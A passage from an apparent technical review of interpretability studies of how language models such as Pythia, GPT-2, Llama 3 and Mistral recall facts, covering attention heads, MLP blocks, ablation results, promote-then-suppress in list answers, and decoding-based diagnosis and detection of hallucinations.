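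Suppose a researcher looks for the layer where the answer forms by finding the component after which "Warsaw" first becomes the top token decoded from the residual stream. If the components write in the order of the table, the top token is "Polish" after the subject head and "Warsaw" after the relation head. The relation head therefore seems to supply the answer, although it would write the same thing for France. If the relation head comes first and the subject head second, the subject head seems to supply the answer. If the order is subject head, MLP block, relation head, the MLP block seems to supply it. The three contributions are the same in every case, and only their order determines which one makes "Warsaw" the top token.

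When recall is additive, no single layer forms the answer. The answer does become the top prediction in the residual stream at a particular layer, but that layer need not contain the fact or contribute the most to the answer.

The extraction test undercounts contributors for the same reason. If the three components sit in different layers, none of them produces an extraction event, though each adds at least 2 to the logit of "Warsaw". If the subject head and relation head share a layer, their combined output gives "Warsaw" 5 and no other token more than 4, so that layer produces one. The test can therefore give different results for the same heads depending on whether training put them in the same layer.

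Real heads fail the top-token test in the same way. When Pythia is asked which sport Tom Brady plays, the top token for head L17H30 is "players", and "football" ranks 29th. The head still adds 0.90 to the logit of "football", more than half of what L22H15 adds with "football" as its top token. But L17H30 also adds 1.68 to the logit of "players", so a head that raises the answer's logit does not necessarily help the answer against every competing token.

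### Removing and swapping contributions

Chughtai and colleagues tested the importance of each group by ablating its direct path to the logits. They didn't remove the group's output entirely because later components might have compensated. The table shows how much the loss rose, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the prompts.

| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
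|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Plays in the league called | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
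| Is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Every removal makes the predictions worse, some drastically. Without the relation heads' direct contribution, the typical probability of the correct country for a landmark falls from about 60 percent to under 2 percent. The groups differ in size, though, so the columns show the effects of removing unequal parts of the network. The figures also depend on which heads fall into which class. Removing the subject heads does little harm to predictions about sports, but seven of the ten strongest heads for those questions are classed as mixed, and mixed heads also carry subject information.

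Ablation shows that relation heads and MLP blocks matter, but not whether they carry information about the subject. To test that, the researchers took the outputs of the five strongest relation heads from a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. On average, the model did no worse for sports, and the answer's log-probability did not fall for countries, though its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. Swapping all the MLP outputs at the last position made no difference on average for sports, but it did for some other relations, and the paper does not explain why.

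The dataset has only 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, and it favours simple categories such as sports, countries and cities. The researchers wanted facts with one clear answer that the first token mostly identifies. They kept only prompts where the answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it was usually first. Common words suit the method because heads tend to write them with larger vectors. The additive pattern still appeared for rarer words, but it was often less distinct in the decoded outputs.

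The results may also depend on the relations chosen. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of answers a relation allows helps predict how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

All three kinds of head appeared in brief tests on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which covered only sports and countries. Geva and colleagues counted extraction events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the two accounts of recall differ partly because the studies measured different things, not because they used different models.

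In Pythia-6.9B, the kinds of contribution were harder to separate. One relation head, L26H6, favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Earlier heads had evidently copied the player's sport to the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, so the clear division in Pythia-2.8B may not hold in them.

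### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a larger experiment on the same model. The researchers studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with a solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which greatly improved the model's performance and did not favour any of the three sports. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent, which they acknowledge may let in some lucky guesses.

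They used path patching to rank components by their direct effect on the logits. For each head and MLP output at the last position, they swapped in the output from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport and measured how much the logit difference between the two athletes' sports changed. Only a few components had much effect. Most of the important heads attended to the last token of the athlete's name, and the most important head was L16H20.

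The weights of L16H20 are nearly enough to identify an athlete's sport. The Google DeepMind team multiplied the head's matrix by the unembedding rows for the three sports to get a linear classifier, with no further training. Applied to the residual stream at the last name token just before layer 16, the classifier identified the sport for 98 percent of the athletes. The full model scored 100 percent, which was guaranteed by how the athletes were selected.

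This does not contradict additive recall, because the design leaves out the relation's contribution. The answer to both prompts in each swap is a sport, so a relation head writes almost the same output in both, and swapping that output has little effect. Any equal boost to all sports would also cancel out of the logit difference. The classifier chooses only among three sports, so the correct sport never has to outscore "NBA" or "games". In the invented model, the subject head alone would likewise score perfectly if the only choice were between "Warsaw" and "Paris". Nanda and colleagues guess that the solved example raises the logits of all sports, and cite Chughtai and colleagues' results in support.

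L16H20, L21H9 and L22H17 are all important for extracting the sport in *Fact Finding*, and Chughtai and colleagues class all three as subject heads for sports. But *Fact Finding* shows that these heads do not work independently. L16H20 also writes to the residual stream at the last name token, and the second to sixth most important heads get much of their effect by reading what it wrote there. The heads' contributions add up at the last position, but L16H20 helped produce several of them. The *Fact Finding* team thinks the later heads mostly strengthen the signal, which makes the model more confident but rarely changes its answer.

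*Fact Finding* also traced the sport back to where the model looks it up. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The classifier built from L16H20 was already about 90 percent accurate at layer 6. It also did fairly well when the model was given only the name, so this stage hardly depends on the question.

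The lookup, like the extraction, has no single location. Accuracy rose gradually over several MLP blocks, and the team could not assign the facts to particular neurons. They tested whether certain neurons respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and output all the model's stored facts about Jordan. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. But when they replaced neurons one at a time, the effects on different facts were only weakly correlated. Nanda later called the overall results fairly negative. He still rated the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted bias.

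Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) repeated part of the analysis on an 18-layer model. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9 and found a basketball feature at the token "Jordan". It then passed the feature's vector through each attention head and decoded the result. The outputs of many heads in many layers decoded to words such as "basket" and "NBA", and the top five heads were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produced baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature. The analysis compared "basketball" with "golf", so it also leaves out whatever raises all sports. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but it suggests that even the subject's share of the answer reaches the last position through many heads.

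## Questions with several correct answers in Llama 3 and Mistral

A model listing three cities in France has to recall a French city three times without repeating one. Yan and Jia used such lists to study recall when a question has several correct answers. They tested two 32-layer chat models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct.

They consider two ways a model might avoid repeating itself. It could keep track of the answers it has given and promote a different one at each step, or it could promote all the answers every time and then suppress those already given. They conclude that both models do the second, which they call a promote-then-suppress mechanism.

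### Countries, artists and actors

The three datasets pair countries with cities, artists with songs, and actors with films. Yan and Jia left out subjects with fewer than three known answers. The models wrote three answers to each question by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The table shows how many lists had all three answers correct with the first of three prompt wordings.

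| Question | Subjects | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs of an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films of an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

Yan and Jia suggest several reasons for the low figures for songs and films. Many of the artists and actors are obscure, and the datasets may be older than the models' knowledge. Scoring was also strict, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the dataset listed only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

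The analysis uses only correct lists, which contain no repeated answers, so the results cover only cases where suppression worked. The main plots also give each dataset equal weight, so the 122 countries count as much as the 1,285 actors.

An earlier version of the paper used a single prompt wording for each model and dataset. The published version uses three, although its limitations section still mentions only one. When Llama 3 is asked for cities, the wordings are "List three cities from", "Name three cities located in" and "Give the names of three cities in". Both versions describe the same patterns at the same layers, so the averages don't seem to depend on one exact wording. But the three wordings are similar, and the published plots average over them. The questions behind each average also differ, since Mistral got 965 film lists right with one wording and 528 with another.

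Individual components may be less stable than these averages. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, decoded each attention head and MLP output in Llama-2-7B separately and measured how accurately it could classify text. The components' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 between prompts with different solved examples, but only 0.34 between two randomly chosen prompt templates.

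### What each layer adds

At each step, Yan and Jia gave the model the prompt and its own list up to the next answer. If the model's complete list is Paris, Lyon and Marseille, for example, the input at the second step is "List three cities from France: 1. Paris 2." They decoded the attention and MLP outputs of every layer at the last position, using the final vector's normalization scale, and tracked the first token of the subject and of each of the three answers.

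In the middle layers, the attention outputs have clearly positive logits for "France" at all three steps. At layer 25, they also raise the three cities, but these logits stay close to zero and well below the earlier ones for "France". The MLP outputs have positive logits for all three cities from the middle layers onward, much larger than those from attention. They raise "Lyon" and "Marseille" even when the model is about to write "Paris", and they still raise "Paris" after the model has written it. The MLP logits also grow from one step to the next.

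From about layer 28, attention lowers the logits of answers already in the list. It gives "Paris" a negative logit at the second step, and both "Paris" and "Lyon" negative logits at the third. The MLP logits for those answers fall at about the same layer. In the final layers, attention and MLPs both raise the answers' logits again, especially for answers not yet listed.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) found a similar order using causal tests on controlled families of factual prompts. Information about the relation began to control the output at the last position in the middle layers, but the model committed to a particular answer only in late layers. The paper distinguishes information being available from the model being committed to it. In the list experiment, the decoded outputs favour several cities long before the last layers determine which one comes next.

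Attention promotes the answers clearly for cities but barely for songs and films, a difference that the averages don't show. The description of attention as copying the subject and MLP blocks as supplying the answers therefore fits songs and films better than cities. For cities, attention also seems to bring over some of the answer, as it did in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Attention may still carry information about songs and films despite the weak readings, because a title's first token is often an ordinary word. For example, attention could pass on a good deal about *The Iron Lady* without promoting the token "The".

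Film titles that share a first token cause another problem. When Llama 3 has listed *The Devil Wears Prada* and is about to add *The Iron Lady*, "The" can't count as both suppressed for the first film and promoted for the second.

Yan and Jia did not centre the logits. Their finding that late layers favour unused answers over used ones is therefore more secure than their finding that MLP blocks promote all three answers, because the first compares tokens within the same output.

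The plots also follow only the three answers that the model goes on to give, so they can't show whether the MLP blocks promote every French city, or promote French cities more than German ones. In Pythia, the MLP outputs at the last position promoted capitals all over Europe when the question was about England. To find out whether the promotion in Llama 3 and Mistral depends on the subject, Yan and Jia had to intervene on the models.

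### Separating the sources

They first used causal tracing to find which words in the prompt matter, adding noise to either the subject's tokens or the previous answers. In both cases, the recovered probability of the next answer peaked at about 0.55 or more. When the subject was noisy, restoring MLP outputs helped most in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last position, while restoring attention outputs helped most in the middle layers at the last position. When the previous answers were noisy, the effect of restoring attention outputs peaked again in the last layers.

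These results show that the model depends on the earlier answers, but they don't show whether it uses them to recall new cities or to avoid repeating old ones. To find out, Yan and Jia developed a separate decoding method for each kind of block.

**Token Lens** splits an attention output according to the tokens that the heads attend to. Let T be a chosen group of tokens, such as those of the subject's name. For head i of a layer, let p_ij be the attention weight from the last position to token j, and v_ij the value vector that the head reads there. The part of the head's output that comes from T is

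h_i = Σ p_ij v_ij, summed over the tokens j in T

Yan and Jia join these vectors for all n heads and multiply by the layer's output matrix W_O, which gives the part of the whole attention output that comes from T:

a_T = W_O · Concat(h_1, …, h_n)

They then decode a_T like any other output. Multiplying the joined vectors by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each head's vector by its own part of W_O and adding the results. Token Lens therefore splits a whole layer's attention output by source token, as Chughtai and colleagues do for a single head.

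Here is an invented late layer after "List three cities from France: 1. Paris 2.", with all other tokens contributing nothing:

| Attention from the last position to | France | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| The last position itself | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Full attention output | −1 | −2 | +3 |

Decoding only the full output would show that the layer lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2. Token Lens shows that attention to the earlier "Paris" lowers it by 4, while attention to the last position raises it by 2.

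**MLP differences** show how the decoded MLP outputs change under attention knockout. Yan and Jia ran the model again with the attention weights from the last position to the chosen tokens set to zero, in every head and every layer. If m is a layer's MLP output in the normal run and m′ its output in the second run, the measure is

U · Norm(m) − U · Norm(m′)

where U is the unembedding matrix. A positive value for "Lyon" means that the MLP block gives "Lyon" a higher logit when the last position can read the chosen tokens.

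Unlike in Geva and colleagues' version of knockout, the remaining attention weights do not increase to make up for the blocked ones. But because Yan and Jia block all layers at once, a late MLP difference includes the effects of every change in the layers below. It therefore doesn't show that the late block itself converts "France" into "Lyon", since an earlier block may have done so. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot separate recall from the amplification of facts already in the residual stream.

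### The subject, the previous answers and the last position

Attention to the subject strongly raises the subject's own logit in the middle layers. It raises the answers' logits less, mainly at layer 25, where it accounts for the small rise seen in the full attention output. From about layer 28, attention to the subject lowers the subject's logit instead, which helps the model avoid answering "France" when asked for a city in France.

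The MLP differences for the subject are positive for all three answers from the middle layers onward, and negative for the subject itself in the late layers, especially at the second and third steps. This is the paper's best evidence that the MLP blocks use the subject to promote answers. The differences may underestimate this effect because, at the second step, the last position can still attend to "Paris", which reveals the country, and other words after the subject may also carry information about the subject.

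In the final layers, attention to a previous answer lowers that answer's logit. The MLP blocks also give the answer a lower logit when the last position can attend to it than when it can't. Yan and Jia conclude that attention starts the suppression and the MLP blocks amplify it. The timing leaves this open, because the MLP difference between those two conditions turns negative for "Paris" at about layer 27, while the full attention output does so at about layer 28. Attention may first pass on a signal that "Paris" is already in the list, in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode as a lower logit.

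Previous answers also help the model recall new ones. When the last position can attend to "Paris", the MLP blocks give "Lyon" and "Marseille" higher logits, though the subject has a larger effect. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses earlier computation, because it was already promoting "Lyon" and "Marseille" when it wrote "Paris".

A simpler possibility is that "Paris" shows what kind of word should come next. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that when the prompt includes a solved example, head L8H6 attends to the capital in that example. They think the head helps the model identify the type of answer needed, which is the name of a capital. A list could work in the same way, with each finished item serving as an example for the next. Comparing "Lyon" with a German city would help distinguish the two explanations, since an example of the right kind of word should raise the scores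 of both cities.

From layer 28 onward, attention from the last position to itself raises the logits of all three answers, and the next answer gets the highest logit at each step. By then, the vector at that position contains information that earlier blocks added about the subject and the list. The heads may therefore be strengthening a choice that was largely determined by then.

In the final layers, the MLP differences for the last position are unexpectedly negative for the subject and all three answers, and most negative for the next answer. This means the MLP blocks promote the answers more when the last position cannot attend to itself. Yan and Jia interpret this as a possible backup mechanism and compare it with heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers remove the heads that normally copy a name.

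Weaker suppression could have a similar effect. *Copy Suppression* found that removing those name-copying heads leaves two later heads with less to suppress, which accounts for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads in that task. Nobody has shown that the MLP blocks in Llama 3 and Mistral respond for the same reason.

Normalization could also produce negative differences without any change in the MLP block. Suppose that an MLP output gives "Lyon" a logit of 6, "Marseille" 4 and "Paris" 3. If the knockout makes the final vector 10 percent shorter, and each run uses its own scale, the same MLP output gives logits of 6.67, 4.44 and 3.33. Subtracting these from the original logits gives −0.67, −0.44 and −0.33, with the most negative value for the next answer, as in the experiment. Decoding both runs with one fixed scale would rule this out.

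### Whether promotion and suppression are separate

Yan and Jia also asked whether some heads recall answers while others prevent repetition. They decoded the output of every head at the last position and recorded the logits of the subject and the three answers. For each layer, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the heads' logits. A head promotes a token if its logit for that token is more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean, and suppresses it if the logit is more than one standard deviation below. For each prompt, a head counts as promoting if it promotes at least one of the four tokens, and as suppressing if it suppresses at least one, so the same head can count as both.

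Heads that often promote also tend to suppress often, at all three steps. Most heads do both at fairly low rates. The paper suggests that recall and suppression may not be independent.

The correlation could arise without any connection between the two. Some heads write larger vectors than others, and a head with large outputs will cross both thresholds more often. Imagine heads whose logits for the four tokens are independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on the layer's mean:

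| Spread of the head's logits, relative to the layer's standard deviation | Promotion rate | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9% | 9% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 77% | 77% |

The two rates are perfectly correlated, although none of these heads favours any token. The thresholds are also relative to the layer, so if every head in a layer raises "Paris", the heads that raise it least can count as suppressing it. The plotted rates average over both models, although a head in Llama 3 has no natural counterpart in Mistral.

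*Copy Suppression* gives a better reason to expect a connection, because head L10H7 in GPT-2 small acts on words that earlier layers already predict. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers tested both steps on the head's weights. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends most strongly to that same token. For 84.7 percent, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

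If heads in Llama 3 and Mistral work this way, they attend to "Paris" because the MLP blocks have promoted "Paris" again. Suppression would then have to come after promotion, and would be stronger for answers the model was more likely to repeat. The same heads could also suppress "France" in the late layers, since attention promotes it earlier and it appears in the prompt.

Yan and Jia did not identify or remove such heads. For the knockout runs, they report the decoded MLP outputs but not whether the model writes "Paris" a second time. Some evidence comes from a related model, Llama-2-7B, in which Chang and colleagues examined the five heads that were worst at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Three of them attended strongly to the labels in the solved examples. The more these heads attended to "positive", the lower the score they gave it, with correlations from −0.89 to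 −0.97. The researchers did not see this behaviour in their other classification tasks.

Heads of this kind seem to respond to repetition, whether or not the repeated word is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined heads that earlier work had linked to suppressing false statements in the prompt. Strengthening them did not reliably make GPT-2 give more true answers, and the paper suggests that they oppose copying in general. A model listing several answers needs this general suppression, because the answers it must avoid repeating are correct.

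Models also seem to learn promotion before suppression. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied sentences with a repeated name in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Partway through training, the models did worse than chance at choosing the other name, and their tendency to write the repeated one was already hurting their accuracy. Attention heads that lower the repeated name's score became useful later.

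Suppression may work less well when there are many words to suppress. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a task in which the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Certain heads attend to the repeated objects and lower their scores, but the model starts to fail as the number of objects grows.

Longer lists of cities also contain errors more often, since each added city is another chance for a mistake. When Yan and Jia asked for five cities, Llama 3 got 92 of 167 lists right (55 percent), and for ten cities it got 56 of 154 (36 percent). If Llama 3 gets each city right with the same probability, its 72.6 percent success rate with three cities implies about 90 percent per city. That predicts 59 percent for five cities and 34 percent for ten, close to the actual results. For Mistral, the same calculation predicts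 54 and 29 percent, and the actual results are 52 and 29. These results give no evidence that suppression fails more often as lists grow to ten cities.

Yan and Jia repeated the token analysis on lists of five films, the only longer lists for which both models produced at least 100 correct cases. The patterns at the fourth and fifth answers matched those at the first three.

### The rise in the final layers

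In Llama 3 and Mistral, the answers' logits rise in the final layers, whereas in GPT-2 small the last layer lowers the probability of the correct capital. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. For example, if the only two tokens were "Lyon", with a logit of 10, and "the", with a logit of 9, "Lyon" would have a probability of 73 percent. If the last layer then added 2 to the logit of "Lyon" and 4 to the logit of "the", the probability of "Lyon" would drop to 27 percent, even though decoding that layer's output would show a positive logit for "Lyon".

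The prompts also differ. After "2." in a list of cities, few continuations except a city make sense, whereas a sentence about a capital can continue in other ways. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is", the country's peak probability at layer 9 of GPT-2 small fell from 50 to 5 percent, and "located" became the top token in almost every case. Adding a solved example removed the difference between the wordings. A half-finished list may also make the final drop smaller, as solved examples did in GPT-2 small.

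Yan and Jia suggest that the final rise helps to regulate the model's confidence, and Lv and colleagues explain the fall in GPT-2 small the same way. Confidence regulation could produce either a rise or a fall, so neither is strong evidence for it. To find out whether the models differ, one could measure the answer's centred logit and its probability before and after the last layer, using the same prompts for both groups of models.

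## What the readings show when the model answers wrongly

Most of the experiments so far kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so they show which readings accompany a right answer, but not whether those readings change when the answer is wrong. Comparing readings for right and wrong answers could show where recall fails. It could also provide a warning of hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as fact.

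### Missing facts and unselected facts

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues studied errors in Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their roughly 80,000 prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset that states facts in several wordings, and covered only relations that give each subject a single answer. They counted a response as correct if the true answer began with the model's most likely capitalized token.

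When a model answers correctly, early MLP blocks enrich the subject and attention then extracts the answer. Yu and colleagues asked which of these two steps had failed when the answer was wrong. They decoded the MLP output of every layer at the last subject position and recorded the true answer's best rank across layers. If that rank was outside the top 1 percent of the vocabulary (320th place in Llama-2, 502nd in the other two models), they called the mistake an enrichment error, meaning that the MLP blocks had not supplied the fact. Otherwise, they called it an extraction error, meaning that the fact was available but attention failed to select it.

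| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment errors, share of wrong answers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of wrong answers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

When the models answered correctly, the true answer nearly always reached the top 1 percent. In early and middle layers, the MLP outputs gave the true answer high average scores both for correct answers and for extraction errors, but much lower average scores for enrichment errors. The researchers also compared the true answer's score in the attention outputs at the last position with the average score of the 100 tokens that the MLP outputs had promoted most at the subject. Attention separated the true answer from these tokens much less well in both kinds of error than in correct answers.

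The top 1 percent is a lenient threshold in a model with about 30 layers, because the true answer can pass by reaching it in any one of them. If the answer's rank were random and independent in each layer, it would pass about a quarter of the time. Real ranks are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but some extraction errors probably involve facts the model never learned.

Some of the error labels are also doubtful. The dataset gives Germany as the answer to "Vladmir Nabokov was born in", so Llama-2's "Russia" counts as an extraction error, although Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. After "Korrespodent is formed in", the expected answer is Ukraine and the model writes "April". The paper lists this as an enrichment error, but the model may have been starting a date.

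To test the two explanations causally, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings in prompts that the model got wrong. They kept the noise samples that reduced the wrong answer's lead over the true one, then swapped individual outputs between the noisy and original runs. The outputs with the largest effects came mostly from early MLP blocks at the last subject position for enrichment errors, and mostly from upper attention blocks at the last position for extraction errors.

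This agrees with the decoding results, but noise can only weaken whatever was producing the wrong answer, not supply a fact the model lacks. On average, the selected noise reduced the natural log of the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's from 11.7 to 2.3, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as likely. The test is therefore better evidence of where the wrong answer comes from than of where the model fails to recall the right one.

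The two groups also differ outside the network's later layers. In both, the subject's embedding is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one, but both associations are much stronger in extraction errors. The average output entropy is 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors. Higher entropy means less certainty, so these figures contradict the paper's description of the model as less certain when it makes enrichment errors.

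Yu and colleagues then used decoded outputs to train the models on questions the models had answered wrongly. In addition to the usual training objective, they trained the models to raise the true answer's probability in the decoded MLP outputs, and its probability relative to the wrong answer in the decoded attention outputs. They tested the models on rephrased versions of the same questions. On questions from Google searches, Llama-2 answered 47.6 percent correctly, compared with 41.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The corresponding figures were 46.9 and 37.9 percent for Pythia, and 43.8 and 34.4 percent for GPT-J. Across this dataset and a second one about common misconceptions, the models still correctly answered 89 to 96 percent of the questions they had previously got right.

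The gain shows that decoded outputs can be useful in training, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis that early MLP blocks are responsible for missing facts. The extra objectives applied to the attention and MLP blocks in layers 20 to 25, not to those early blocks.

### The same fact in two wordings

A model may answer wrongly because it has not learned the fact. To rule this out, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, wrote more than 30,000 prompts based on CounterFact, wording each fact in different ways, and studied cases where Llama-2-7B-chat answered one wording correctly and another wrongly. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but its response to "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" was that this was not clear from the biographical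 information provided.

The researchers decoded the residual stream at the last position and tracked the first token of the right answer in both prompts and the first token of the wrong output. For each relation, they found the layer before the output where each token most often ranked first, and the layer where it most often ranked in the top five. They then averaged these peak frequencies over the relations.

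| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful prompt | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, failed prompt | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong output, failed prompt | 68.0% | 92.7% |

When the model answered correctly, the right answer's probability typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32 and stayed high. When it answered wrongly, that probability usually stayed low throughout, and the wrong output became visible only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors happen because the model doesn't retrieve a fact it has stored. But sometimes the right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer and was later overtaken, so retrieval alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

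The decoded block outputs suggest how the right answer loses to a wrong one. In successful prompts, attention and MLP blocks contribute about equally to the right answer around layer 20. In failed prompts, they also promote it somewhat at that depth, but late MLP blocks then suppress it and promote the wrong output. Late suppression alone doesn't indicate an error, because the last layer of GPT-2 small also lowers the probability of correct capitals.

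Jiang and colleagues also set single attention and MLP outputs to zero in more than 200 pairs of prompts. Removing early outputs at the subject affected wrong answers much less than right ones. They suggest that the model had not processed the subject properly in the failed prompts. But an answer such as "not clear" fits almost any subject, so it would probably depend less on the subject even if the early layers had worked normally.

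The same problem affects the layer curves. When the researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. Almost half of the errors therefore didn't name an entity of the right kind, and these often began with an ordinary word. Such words may emerge late even in good sentences. Comparing right entities only with wrong ones would show how much of the difference comes from the error itself.

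Curves of the output token's probability at each stage predict errors well on this dataset. A linear classifier given only this curve was 83.9 percent accurate for Llama-2-7B-chat. Adding the curve from the tuned lens, which passes each vector through a fitted map before decoding it, raised accuracy to 87.9 percent. With both curves, accuracy was 87.8 percent for Llama-2-13B-chat, 86.5 percent for OPT-6.7B and 82.2 percent for Pythia-6.9B. The researchers chose the test curves at random, so the classifier had seen the same relations and prompt templates in training. It may have learned partly to recognize wordings that tend to fail.

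### A remembered fact against a false statement

The prompt can also supply the wrong answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". Which answer is wrong depends on what the user wants, and the paper treats "Google" as the answer that follows the instruction. Across 10,000 prompts for each model, the remembered answer beat the false one in only 4 percent of cases in GPT-2 small and 30 percent in Pythia-6.9B.

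For each block and attention head, the researchers subtracted the decoded logit of the remembered word from that of the false word. In GPT-2 small, this difference is close to zero in layers 0 to 4. From layer 5 onward, the attention blocks mostly favour the false word. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a replication, reports peaks of about 1.3 in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 9, and at most about 0.7 in any MLP block. The last attention block instead favours the remembered word by about 0.8.

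A few heads account for much of this:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Word favoured | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | False | 75% of layer 7's contribution |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | False | 65% of layer 9's contribution |
| L10H7 | Remembered | 33% of the whole network's contribution |
| L11H10 | Remembered | 37% of the whole network's contribution |

Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 also suppress the country's name when GPT-2 small recalls a capital. When the prompt contains a false word, they attend mainly to that word and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, but don't promote the remembered word. They make "Apple" more likely only by lowering the logit of "Google", so some other part of the network must supply the fact.

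Interventions confirm that these heads affect the model's answer. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention weights from the last position to the false word by five, leaving the other weights unchanged, the share rose to 50 percent. The same change to three heads in layers 17, 20 and 21 of Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

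But many of these answers may not come from memory. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that in 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the right answer, as in "Honda Aviator". With the attention weights multiplied by ten, GPT-2 answered 71 percent of these prompts correctly but only 23 percent of the others. In Pythia-6.9B, the intervention raised the rate of correct answers on prompts without the answer in the subject's name from about 30 percent to about 40 percent.

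These names also weaken another of the original findings. Ortu and colleagues saw the remembered answer at the subject's position in early layers of GPT-2 small, which looked like subject enrichment. Dotsinski and colleagues did not see it there in prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. They also found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues describe all of them as facts the model knows.

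The wording of the prompt affected the answer as much as the heads did. With a corrected set of prompts, GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer 5 percent of the time. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, so that it no longer repeated the first, the rate rose to 50 percent with no change to the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the heads identified by decoding raised the rate only from 15 to 22 percent. Either no small group of heads determines the answer in that model, or decoding missed the heads that do.

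Because these heads suppress copying in general, strengthening them can also suppress a correct answer given in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one. GPT-2 then gave the right answer less than 90 percent of the time with the weights multiplied by five, and less than 70 percent with them multiplied by ten.

### Detecting errors from entropy

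Following the right answer through a network requires knowing what it is, which a practical error detector cannot do. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, therefore measured only how concentrated each reading is. They decoded three vectors in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. After turning each set of logits into probabilities, they computed the entropy

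H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the probability of token t. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 96 numbers per answer. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns go with errors. The researchers normalized each vector by itself, so the entropies don't reflect how much a block contributes to the stream.

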